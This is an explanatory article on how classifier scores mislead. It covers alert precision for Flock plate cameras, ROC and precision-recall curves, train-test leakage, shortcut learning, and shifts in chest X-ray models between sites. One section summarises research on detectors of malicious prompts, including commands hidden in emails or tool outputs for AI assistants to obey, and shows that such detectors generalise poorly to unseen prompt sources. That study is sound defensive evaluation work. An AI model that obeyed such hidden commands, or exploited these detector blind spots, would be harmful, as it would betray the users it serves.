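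Flock claims "more than 96%" accuracy and, according to Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an article by a public relations firm, has also claimed in litigation to capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately. Both claims could be true if the first counts characters and the second counts whole plates, though the article says they appear to conflict. If 99% of characters were read correctly and errors were independent, 93% of plates would be read correctly, and 99% is also "more than 96%". Flock has not published the method behind either figure, so we can't tell whether they are consistent.

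Precision changes much more when it is measured on alerts instead of plates. When the software misreads an ordinary driver's plate, the misread usually matches nothing on the hotlist and nobody notices. Police see only the few misreads that happen to match, along with the few wanted vehicles that actually drove past.

How few depends on the number of plates scanned, which the police don't give, so the volume used here is an assumption. CBS News reported that Roseville had 10 devices and approval for 10 more. Flock Safety's *Truckee CA PD*, a public page of usage figures for another Californian town, lists 122,997 vehicles detected by 25 cameras in 30 days, or about 4,900 per camera. Flock Safety's *Oakland CA PD* implies nearly the same rate for that city's 293 cameras. At that rate, 20 cameras would record about 2.4 million vehicles in two years.

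On that assumption, about one scan in 2,400 led to a false alert. If the software misread a quarter of all plates, only about one misread in 600 matched the hotlist. If the true number of scans was ten times higher, both rates were ten times lower. In either case 29% of alerts were correct, so we can infer very little from that figure about how often the cameras read a plate correctly.

Much of the press coverage confused the precision of alerts with the accuracy of plate reading. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, gives 29% in the headline as the rate of correct readings. Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10* (2026) makes the same error in its headline. If ten times as many wanted vehicles had driven past the same cameras, with the same hotlist, there would have been about 4,160 correct alerts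 and still about 1,011 false ones. Precision would have been 80%, although the cameras would have read plates no better than before.

None of this shows that the cameras worked well. Flock attributed the errors partly to a "particularly unique deployment", with older hardware and cameras higher and farther from the traffic than it recommends. Roseville had also set them to photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing faces. Flock said performance had since improved significantly, but the police disputed this. Red Banyan describes a message from April 2025 in which a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the previous week's 17 flagged plates were wrong.

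If Flock's explanation is right, the cameras misread more plates in Roseville than in optimal conditions, and reweighting a test done in optimal conditions would not have predicted the result. Rarity and poor images both lower precision. To separate their effects, we would need to know how many plates the cameras scanned and check an ordinary sample of reads.

The 1,011 misreads also aren't independent. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), the cameras misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8. A few regular commuters whose plates are easily misread could account for many of the false alerts.

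Roseville's police say that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the hotlist entry, and an officer must then see the physical plate before stopping anyone. A check like that makes low precision tolerable when it would otherwise be dangerous. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over plate readers, reports in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) that officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, detained a couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread their plate.

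The police also point out that the 71% applies to alerts, not to searches, in which an officer looks up a vehicle. But a search for the right number would presumably miss a plate that the software had misread, and nobody has counted these misses.

Flock's website says that only nine of every million alerts are flagged as inaccurate, according to *Clocking Flock* in Security Management, but the magazine could not verify this. The figure counts only reported errors, so an alert that an officer finds to be false but doesn't report would count as accurate. At Roseville's rate, a million alerts would include about 710,000 misreads.

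An alert can also be wrong when the software has read the plate correctly. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers two months of alerts from in-car cameras made by a different company, Axon. In 161 cases, officers confirmed the plate but found the car was not stolen. Delays in updating the list are one cause. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle.

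Red Banyan adds these together and concludes that about one alert in three was false, but that is the share only among alerts with one of two particular outcomes. The alerts involved 5,911 distinct plates, and for 4,575 of them the recorded outcome was "no action taken", which the system also enters when an officer selects nothing. The precision of all the alerts is therefore unknown, and the inspector general warns that the records are incomplete.

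### Why ROC curves don't show the effect

So far the threshold has been fixed. Two common plots show how performance changes as it varies. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

A ROC curve doesn't depend on prevalence, so it stays the same under label shift. Recall is computed only from the pedestrian images, and the false-positive rate only from the others. The road classifier's operating point has a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.0015 whether pedestrians are 1 in 100 images or 1 in 1,000. On the precision-recall plot, precision at that operating point drops from 0.80 to 0.28 when pedestrians become that much rarer.

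The horizontal axis of a ROC plot normally runs from 0 to 1, so a false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent. But with a recall of 60% and 1 pedestrian per 1,000 images, that rate would give a precision below 6%.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate the drop in precision with two sets of 20 cases. One has 10 positives and 10 negatives, and the other has 5 positives and 15 negatives. A classifier with a recall and specificity of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets, but its precision is 6 / 10 = 0.60 on the first and 3 / 9 = 0.33 on the second. They also point out that random guessing gives an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve whatever the class mix, but an area equal to the prevalence under the precision-recall curve. For pedestrians, that baseline would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

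They write that precision-recall plots can give an accurate prediction of future performance. This holds only if the test set has the same class mix as the field, which they call the ideal. A precision-recall curve from the road classifier's test set would show 80% precision at 60% recall, and a reader who expected the same in the field would greatly overestimate precision. The ROC curve remains correct under label shift, and anyone who knows the prevalence in the field can use Bayes' rule to calculate precision from it.

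### The dispute over the area under each curve

Researchers often reduce each curve to the area under it and use that single number to compare models. Many hold that the precision-recall area (AUPRC) is better than the ROC area (AUROC) when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

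AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[F(t) / A(t)]

Here t is a threshold equal to the score of a randomly chosen positive case, F(t) is the false-positive rate at that threshold, A(t) is the share of all cases that score above it, and E is the average over the positive cases. The AUROC weights false positives equally at every threshold. The AUPRC divides by A(t), which is small at high thresholds, so false positives with high scores lower it much more.

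Ten images, ranked from highest score to lowest, show how AUROC and AUPRC differ. The only two with pedestrians are second and tenth. Swapping either the first and second images or the ninth and tenth corrects one mistake and raises the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. Average precision, a common estimate of the AUPRC, rises from 0.35 to 0.60 with the first swap but only to 0.36 with the second.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUPRC and the AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter, rather than on class imbalance. If a lab can synthesise only its few most promising drug candidates, errors at the top of the ranking matter most, and the AUPRC is suitable. In early cancer screening, the worst error is giving a low score to a patient who has cancer, so they recommend the AUROC. They also recommend the AUROC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how people will use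 them.

They also object that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups of people in which the class is more common. They prove this for a limiting case that assumes accurate probabilities in the group where the class is rarer. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, optimising for AUPRC improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group, and under one procedure made it worse within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew with the difference in prevalence.

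The belief they criticise is common and often poorly sourced. They used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that state it. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

McDermott and colleagues disagree with Saito and Rehmsmeier less than it seems. They accept that curves are useful for showing people how a model will perform, but criticize using the precision-recall area to choose between models. Saito and Rehmsmeier do call that area effective for comparing classifiers, but their main argument is about reading the plots. McDermott and colleagues respond to the complaint that AUROC values look misleadingly high on imbalanced data by saying that the height of a score is irrelevant when the aim is to rank models. That response helps a researcher choosing between two detectors, but not a carmaker deciding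 whether either one is good enough.

For pedestrian detection, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, their argument favours the AUROC. However, the AUROC also gives weight to thresholds no carmaker would use, such as one at which a tenth of empty roads trigger an alert. A car runs at one operating point. Under label shift, the recall and false-positive rate for each class at that point are enough to calculate precision for any mix of classes, whereas neither area is enough.

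## How can the choice of test data inflate a score?

Restating a report for rarer pedestrians assumes that the road classifier's 60% recall is accurate. That figure may be too high, because some of the 100 test pedestrians may be easier for this classifier than new ones would be. Suppose 40 of them appear in near-copies of training images, and the classifier finds 38 of those but only 22 of the other 60. Its recall on those other 60 is then 37%.

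Leakage occurs when training or tuning uses information that makes the test cases easier than new cases would be. A test set can also be too easy without leakage, if whoever collected it favoured clear cases or if it shares a quirk with the training data.

### Copies on both sides of the split

The simplest way to make a test set is to pick images at random. With video, this puts one frame in the test set and leaves the frame a fraction of a second later in the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of images of data-centre hardware, found that after a random split of its own images, 75% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set.

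The remedy is to find the copies before splitting the data and keep them in the same set. *E-Waste-Bench* computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each image, groups each central image with those whose fingerprints differ from its own by at most 6 bits, and assigns each whole group to either training or testing. The measured leakage is then zero, although copies that the fingerprints fail to match could still end up in both sets.

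Fingerprints can also match images that aren't duplicates. Wildlife cameras take bursts of nearly identical frames when an animal passes, and they photograph the same background for months. But in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of such cameras in the UK, dark and over-exposed frames had similar fingerprints even when they showed different things, so the researchers accepted a match only if a neural network also rated the two images as similar.

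Established test sets also contain copies of training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audited the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets that researchers use to compare time-series classifiers. In 17 of them, at least one test series was identical to a training series. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series were identical to a training series.

### The same patient or the same street

A test image can look different from every training image and still come from the same source as one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that used tissue images to predict gene mutations in new patients, but had images of the same patients in the training and test sets, so its score measured performance on patients already in the training data.

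Baygin and colleagues advise deciding which unit will be new when the model is in use, then holding out that unit. If the model will be used on new patients, all of a patient's images, including those of both eyes, should go on the same side of the split. If it will be used in new hospitals or on new devices, whole hospitals or devices should be held out. For predictions about the future, the test data should come from later dates than the training data. Repeating a split many times and averaging the results makes the score more stable but doesn't correct a wrong choice of unit.

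For many driving models, test scenes can inflate the score if they come from streets in the training data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path, were within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split by district, trained each model once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes. Neither version had been trained on these scenes, but the one from the original split had often been trained on others from the same places.

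The three models that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale when trained on the new split. A baseline model that uses no images lost 1.5 points, which roughly indicates how much of the drop came from other differences between the training sets.

A further comparison suggests that the cause was memorisation of places. The DiffusionDrive model lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Elsewhere it lost 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The original training data had made the model better at driving in places covered by that data, but apparently no better at driving in general. Models trained on the original split could even draw stretches of road that were outside every camera's view.

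Object detection scores may be inflated too. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the SparseDrive model's detection score fell from 0.418 to 0.328 under a geographic split, though some of that drop could be due to harder test scenes. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), the dataset's makers designed the original split for detecting moving objects, and researchers later reused it for models that draw road maps. Those map models lost more than half their accuracy under a geographic split, so the original split can inflate scores far more for one task than for another.

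Löwens and colleagues found some contrary evidence. They removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data, saw no drop for a model called DrivoR, and concluded that memory of places was an unlikely explanation for driving scores. Their test relied partly on artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes and found drops of about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities, but they used two different models. It is still unknown whether memory also helps on re-rendered scenes.

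Splitting by street or person is not always right. Kapoor and Narayanan count sources shared by the training and test data as leakage only if the claim is about cases from other sources. A shuttle bus on a fixed route drives the same streets every day, so its developers should test it on those streets on new days. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* makes the same distinction for recordings of muscle activity. A classifier of hand movements needs test recordings from new people, whereas one that identifies known people needs new recordings of those same people. The archive has datasets that break each of these rules.

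### Preprocessing, features and tuning

Even a careful split can inflate a score if developers process the data first. Suppose a team has few pedestrian images, so it duplicates them so that each appears five times, then puts a random fifth of all images in the test set. For any pedestrian image in the test set, the chance that the other four copies are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every pedestrian image in the test set therefore has an exact copy in the training set. The other classes are unaffected, so the leak inflates only the pedestrian score, which is the one readers most need to trust.

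Choosing features on all the data is harder to spot. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that are pure noise. By luck, about 13 of the measurements will agree with the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients. If the researcher keeps those 13 and only then sets aside half the patients as a test set, each measurement will on average predict at least 85% of the test diagnoses correctly, although none can predict a new patient's diagnosis better than chance.

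Both mistakes can be avoided by splitting the data first and using only the training data for every later step, including scaling the inputs and filling in missing values. The way missing values were filled in was one of the problems Kapoor and Narayanan found when they reran studies on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but the complex models did no better once the leaks were fixed.

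A feature can also reveal the answer. One study used a patient's blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure. No split of the patients into training and test sets would fix this, so someone who knows the subject has to check whether each feature would be available and useful when the prediction is made.

Choosing a model or threshold by its test-set score favours lucky results, and luck matters more when there are few test cases. If fifty variants of a model each truly found 60% of pedestrians and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 71% on 100 test pedestrians but only about 61% on 10,000. Real variants share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

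A team with too little data for separate validation and test sets can use nested cross-validation. The team divides the data into, say, five parts and holds out each in turn as a test set. It chooses the settings using a second round of splits within the remaining four fifths, so the held-out part never influences the choice. With 20 candidate settings and five inner splits, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 training runs, which takes little compute for a small model but is often impossible for a large neural network.

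### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews, from 17 fields, of errors in research that uses machine learning. All 22 found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields at its latest update, in May 2024. In their newsletter essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they call a total of about 650 "a vast underestimate".

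We can't infer from the total what share of research is affected, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Even among those, the rates vary widely: one review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers on law, and another found them in 18 of 122 papers on brain imaging. The survey covers scientific claims, not commercial products.

Recent audits have checked datasets instead of papers, which can expose errors that a paper's text doesn't reveal. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* concludes that the test set isn't independent of the training set in 41 of the UCR archive's 128 datasets, either because the two sets contain exact copies or because they share sources that should have been kept separate. Sixty-five datasets lack the information needed to check for shared sources.

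### Easy cases and the ImageNet dispute

A test set with no leaks can still be too easy if it leaves out hard cases. Annotators often disagree about blurred or half-hidden objects, so developers may be tempted to discard those images. Suppose the road classifier's developers discarded 40 images of barely visible pedestrians, of whom it would have found 10. Including those images would lower its recall from 60% (60 of 100) to 50% (70 of 140). Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

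The best evidence of how much the choice of images matters comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which set out to answer a different question. By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning models against the same two image test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that this overuse had inflated the scores. To check, Recht and colleagues rebuilt both test sets from the original sources, following the original instructions as closely as they could.

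Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test came with 1.7 extra points on the new one, so more accurate models lost less. On ImageNet the figure was 1.1, and the models' ranking barely changed on either dataset. If overuse of the old test images had caused the losses, later models should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to adapt to those images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but acknowledged that overuse could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

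They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in the share of paid annotators who had agreed that an image showed its class.

| Images chosen | Average agreement | Change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---:|---:|
| To match agreement on the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| With agreement of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
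| With the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions. Choosing clearer images was enough to raise average accuracy by about 14 points.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the first version, which was meant to match the old test set. Recht and colleagues had estimated agreement from about ten annotators per image, so each estimate depended partly on chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If we flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads ten times. We would count them as matches for the rigged coins, but they would land heads only about half the time on later flips.

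Most of the new photographs were less clear than ImageNet's, which an earlier round of annotation had already filtered, so a high agreement score for a new photograph was more likely to be luck. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 annotators per image, agreement was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one, which was meant to match it. Correcting for this bias reduced the unexplained drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. The drop was larger when they matched the test sets using five annotators per image instead of ten, as their explanation predicts.

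Both groups thought the new images were harder. Engstrom and colleagues showed that most of the extra difficulty was an unintended result of the matching. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overuse or from other differences between the images.

ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so none of this shows that it is safe to reuse a test set with only 100 pedestrians. Researchers can avoid favoring easy cases by sampling test images before anyone knows how clear they are, keeping the unclear ones, and stating how many images they excluded and why.

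### Test images in web-scale pretraining data

Many developers start with a model that someone else trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. If the test images are also on the web, that training may have included them, however carefully the developers split their own data.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for test images in LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images. They found identical or nearly identical copies of 4.64% of ImageNet's evaluation images and 10.67% of those in OpenImages, another standard dataset. The true rates are probably higher, because a trial of the search settings found only 16% of altered copies, such as cropped, rotated or recoloured ones.

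A model trained on LAION classified 67.7% of the leaked ImageNet images correctly, but only 53.5% of the rest. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since photographs that people copy around the web may be clearer or more typical than others. The leak made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 54.2% with the leaked images and 53.5% without them, but a leak could matter more for a single class. If half of a class's test images had leaked, a 14-point advantage on them would raise the class's recall by 7 points.

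Leakage can even lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 images in ImageNet's evaluation set that were also in its training set, 778 of them with a different label in each. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got only 29% of those 778 right, presumably because it had learned the training labels. Leaving out all 789 images raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%.

The surest way to avoid testing a model on images it was trained on is to use photographs taken after its training data was collected. When OpenAI checked its CLIP model for leaked test images, overlap reached 21.5% in one dataset. The datasets without overlap were synthetic or created after the training data had been gathered. A carmaker's own recordings also avoid the problem, provided nobody has put them online.

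### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in general. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Test images from the same collection usually have the same tags and snow, so the shortcut works on them too and the score stays high.

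Splitting the data by person or street may not prevent an inflated score. Suppose the road classifier's developers had too few images of pedestrians and sent out a second car, with a different camera, to film at busy crossings. The classifier could learn that images with this camera's colours tend to contain people. If 70 of the 100 test pedestrians came from the second car, the classifier might find 55 of those and only 5 of the other 30. The report would show 60% recall, but recall would be about 17% on customers' cars, which have the first camera.

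*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested for this kind of problem in detectors of malicious prompts. A malicious prompt might ask a chatbot for harmful content, or hide a command in an email that an AI assistant has to summarise. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main detector was a linear classifier that used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model.

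On held-out prompts from the same datasets as the training data, the detector had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.997. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out. The AUC over all the left-out prompts was 0.912. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so the share of such pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. Detectors built on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 AUC points.

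Six datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each, though the two columns use somewhat different samples:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
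| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron is a collection of ordinary office emails, none of them malicious, so every error on it is a false alarm. The detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on these emails. A company that relied on the first figure would not expect the detector to block about one in six legitimate emails.

The collection's makeup made shortcuts easy to learn. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Recognising any of those 11 datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly. The sizes and class shares that Fomin lists imply that a program that used only the dataset's identity, and always answered with its more common class, would be right on about 90% of all prompts. A second classifier, using the same activations, could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time.

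This makes shortcuts a plausible cause of the drop, but Fomin doesn't claim to have proved it. In a variant of the detector with more interpretable features, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out. Removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. The drop also occurs in datasets that contain both classes. In five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out. The sixth, which is 95% malicious, had a much larger gap.

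Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets and removing the activation directions that best identify each dataset. Their effects on accuracy on left-out datasets ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 1.75 points.

### Is leaving out a whole dataset too harsh?

The score of 0.912 probably understates how well a finished detector would do. A company would train its detector on all the datasets, so each of Fomin's test detectors had less training data than the finished product would. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole type of attack from training. For example, InjecAgent is the only dataset devoted to commands hidden in the output of software tools that an AI assistant uses. Without it in training, the Llama detector still caught 98.9% of these attacks, but one built on a small Qwen model caught none. Leaving out Enron removes most of the harmless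 emails while keeping two datasets full of malicious ones, so false alarms on office email are to be expected.

Pooling may exaggerate the drop, because the AUC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors. If one detector tends to give higher scores than another, some pairs of prompts will be in the wrong order even when each detector ranks its own prompts well. Datasets with only one class have no AUC of their own, so some pooling is unavoidable. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they depend on using one fixed threshold for every dataset.

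In other ways the test is too lenient. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain similar requests for harmful content, so leaving out only one keeps similar material in training. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A left-out dataset can also contain copies of training cases. *bioLeak* (2026), which introduces software for detecting leakage, reports more than 21,000 near-duplicate pairs in a case study that combined several medical studies. Some of these pairs were probably patients who appeared in more than one study. None of Fomin's test prompts came from an attacker trying to get past this particular detector.

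Whether the test is too harsh therefore depends on the claim. The AUC of 0.997 is a fair estimate for more prompts from the same sources. Attackers keep inventing new prompts, so I expect 0.912 to be closer for a detector in use. Fomin warns, though, that the result could be off in either direction if the datasets don't resemble real traffic. For the road classifier, leaving out a whole city would be too harsh if the car will only drive in cities where the developers have collected data, but about right if the car is sold nationwide.

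Testing on one left-out group is rarely enough, because the loss can vary widely between groups. Leaving out only SafeGuard would have shown a loss of about 1 point, compared with 25 points for leaving out only Jayavibhav.

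## Why do errors change at a new site, over time or with a new sensor?

Even a test set with no leaks or shortcuts comes from particular places, dates and cameras, and a classifier's error rates can change when it is used with others. Label shift, a change in the class mix alone, rescales whole rows of the confusion matrix. Two other kinds of shift also change the proportions within the rows.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

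Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right label for each input, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose the carmaker fits a wider lens, which makes pedestrians look smaller. In the original test, 60 of the 100 pedestrians were at least 50 pixels tall, and the road classifier found 48 of them (80%). It found only 12 of the 40 smaller ones (30%). With the new lens, 70 of every 100 pedestrians are small. If the classifier does as well as before at each size, it finds 24 of the 30 large ones and 21 of the 70 small ones, and recall drops from 60% to 45%.

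Under concept shift, the correct label for an image changes. Suppose 50 of the 900 vehicle images show people on e-scooters, and the carmaker decides to count these riders as pedestrians. The classifier had classified 47 of these images as "vehicle", 2 as "pedestrian" and 1 as "clear road". All 50 now move from the vehicle row to the pedestrian row.

| Pedestrian row | Called clear | Called vehicle | Called pedestrian | Support | Recall |
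|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original test | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Wider lens (covariate shift) | 45 | 10 | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| E-scooter riders added (concept shift) | 31 | 57 | 62 | 150 | 41% |

The new definition doesn't change the classifier's answers, so the column totals stay the same, and someone would have to check labels rather than count alerts to notice the problem. The wider lens does change the number of alerts. A developer who had broken the test results down by pedestrian size could have predicted the 45%, but only because the test included small pedestrians. If the lens also blurs the edges of the picture, and no test image has that kind of blur, the developer could not predict the effect from the old results.

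### Chest X-rays at three sites

Moving a classifier to a new hospital can change the class mix, the images and the labels together. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. For each finding, such as edema (fluid in the lungs), they chose the threshold with the best F1 on NIH validation data. They then tested both models with those thresholds on X-rays from new NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

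| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Source of labels | Software reading radiologists' reports | Consensus of 3 or 5 radiologists | Consensus of 5 radiologists |
| Share taken front to back | 38% | 84% of those with a recorded view | None |
| Share with edema | 2.2% | 16.8% | None |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 2.5% | 30.6% | 10.3% |

The models still ranked patients well at the new sites, but the thresholds often failed.

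| Model | Measure | NIH | New site |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DenseNet-121 | Macro AUROC, 8 findings | 0.857 | 0.824 (Stanford) |
| ViT-B/16 | Macro AUROC, 8 findings | 0.844 | 0.803 (Stanford) |
| DenseNet-121 | Macro AUROC, 10 findings | 0.829 | 0.893 (Hanoi) |
| ViT-B/16 | Macro AUROC, 10 findings | 0.817 | 0.886 (Hanoi) |
| DenseNet-121 | Sensitivity, edema | 0.424 | 0.008 (Stanford) |
| DenseNet-121 | Sensitivity, enlarged heart | 0.409 | 0.136 (Stanford) |
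| ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, collapsed lung tissue | 0.495 | 0.700 (Stanford) |
| ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, fibrosis | 0.202 | 0.447 (Hanoi) |

DenseNet-121 detected edema in one of the 121 Stanford X-rays with the condition, a sensitivity of 0.008, and ViT-B/16 detected it in none. Edema was far more common in the Stanford sample than at NIH, but prevalence alone doesn't change sensitivity.

The published counts imply that DenseNet-121 flagged 34 Stanford X-rays as showing an enlarged heart and was right about roughly 30 of them. That is a precision of 88%, compared with about a third at NIH, but the model missed about 190 of the 220 Stanford X-rays that did show an enlarged heart. A hospital that checked only the flagged X-rays would not have seen these misses and might have been pleased with the model.

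### How ranking survives when a threshold fails

AUROC compares pairs of positive and negative cases, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose five pedestrian images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds three of them. Now suppose a low-contrast camera halves every score, whether or not the image contains a pedestrian. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but the highest pedestrian score is now 0.45, so the classifier finds none of the pedestrians.

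A rough calculation suggests that something similar happened to edema at Stanford. Assume that the scores of X-rays with and without edema follow two bell curves of equal width, and measure distances in standard deviations. The distance d between the two averages then follows from the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. DenseNet-121's AUROC for edema was 0.911 at NIH and 0.83 at Stanford, so d was 1.90 and 1.35, respectively. The sensitivities imply that the threshold was 0.19 above the average score for X-rays with edema at NIH and 2.40 above it at Stanford. Adding d gives the threshold's distance above the average score for X-rays without edema.

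| Average score's distance below the threshold | NIH | Stanford |
|---|---:|---:|
| X-rays with edema | 0.19 | 2.40 |
| X-rays without edema | 2.09 | 3.75 |

On these assumptions, both groups' scores fell by around two standard deviations, which put almost every edema case below the threshold. The gap between the groups narrowed much less, so the AUROC fell fairly little. Chapagai and colleagues did not establish why the scores fell. Stanford's patients were older, and most of its X-rays with a recorded view were taken front to back.

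### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration either changes the scores for a class while keeping their order, or moves the threshold. For the low-contrast camera, lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the old results exactly.

At Stanford, recalibration would recover only part of the lost performance. In the bell-curve model, a threshold low enough to find 42.4% of edema cases again would also flag about 6% of the X-rays without edema. At NIH, the false-positive rate at the same sensitivity was about 2%. Recalibration can't restore the lost separation between the scores of X-rays with and without edema, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

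The new threshold would still be far better than the old one. If edema were as common as in the Stanford sample, about 58% of the flags would be right, compared with 35% at NIH. Chapagai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on a local sample before using a model. That would be sensible even if the images looked the same everywhere, because the threshold with the best F1 depends on how common the finding is.

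They had set out to test another safeguard, the heatmaps that many medical systems display to show which parts of an image influenced a decision. At Stanford, the peak of DenseNet-121's heatmap fell on the marked finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to point to the same findings. Wrong flags usually had heatmaps as plausible as those of correct flags. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 AUROC in error detection from combining a measure of heatmap plausibility with the model's confidence. In Hanoi, the combination made DenseNet-121's error detection worse because the relation between plausible heatmaps and correct answers had reversed.

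Confidence alone was a modest but more reliable guide. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. This filtering cannot recover the 120 edema cases that the model never flagged.

### Why the score rose in Hanoi

Both models ranked patients better in Hanoi than at the hospital whose data they were trained on. Chapagai and colleagues give cleaner labels in Hanoi as a likely reason. At NIH, software had extracted the labels from written reports, so some correct predictions probably counted as errors.

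The effect of wrong labels on AUROC is easy to calculate if the labelling errors have nothing to do with the model's scores. Let α be the share of "positive" X-rays that are really negative, and β the share of "negative" X-rays that are really positive. When one label in a pair is wrong, both X-rays belong to the same class, and the model puts them in the supposedly right order half the time. When both labels are wrong, the right order counts as the wrong one. Together these give:

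Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

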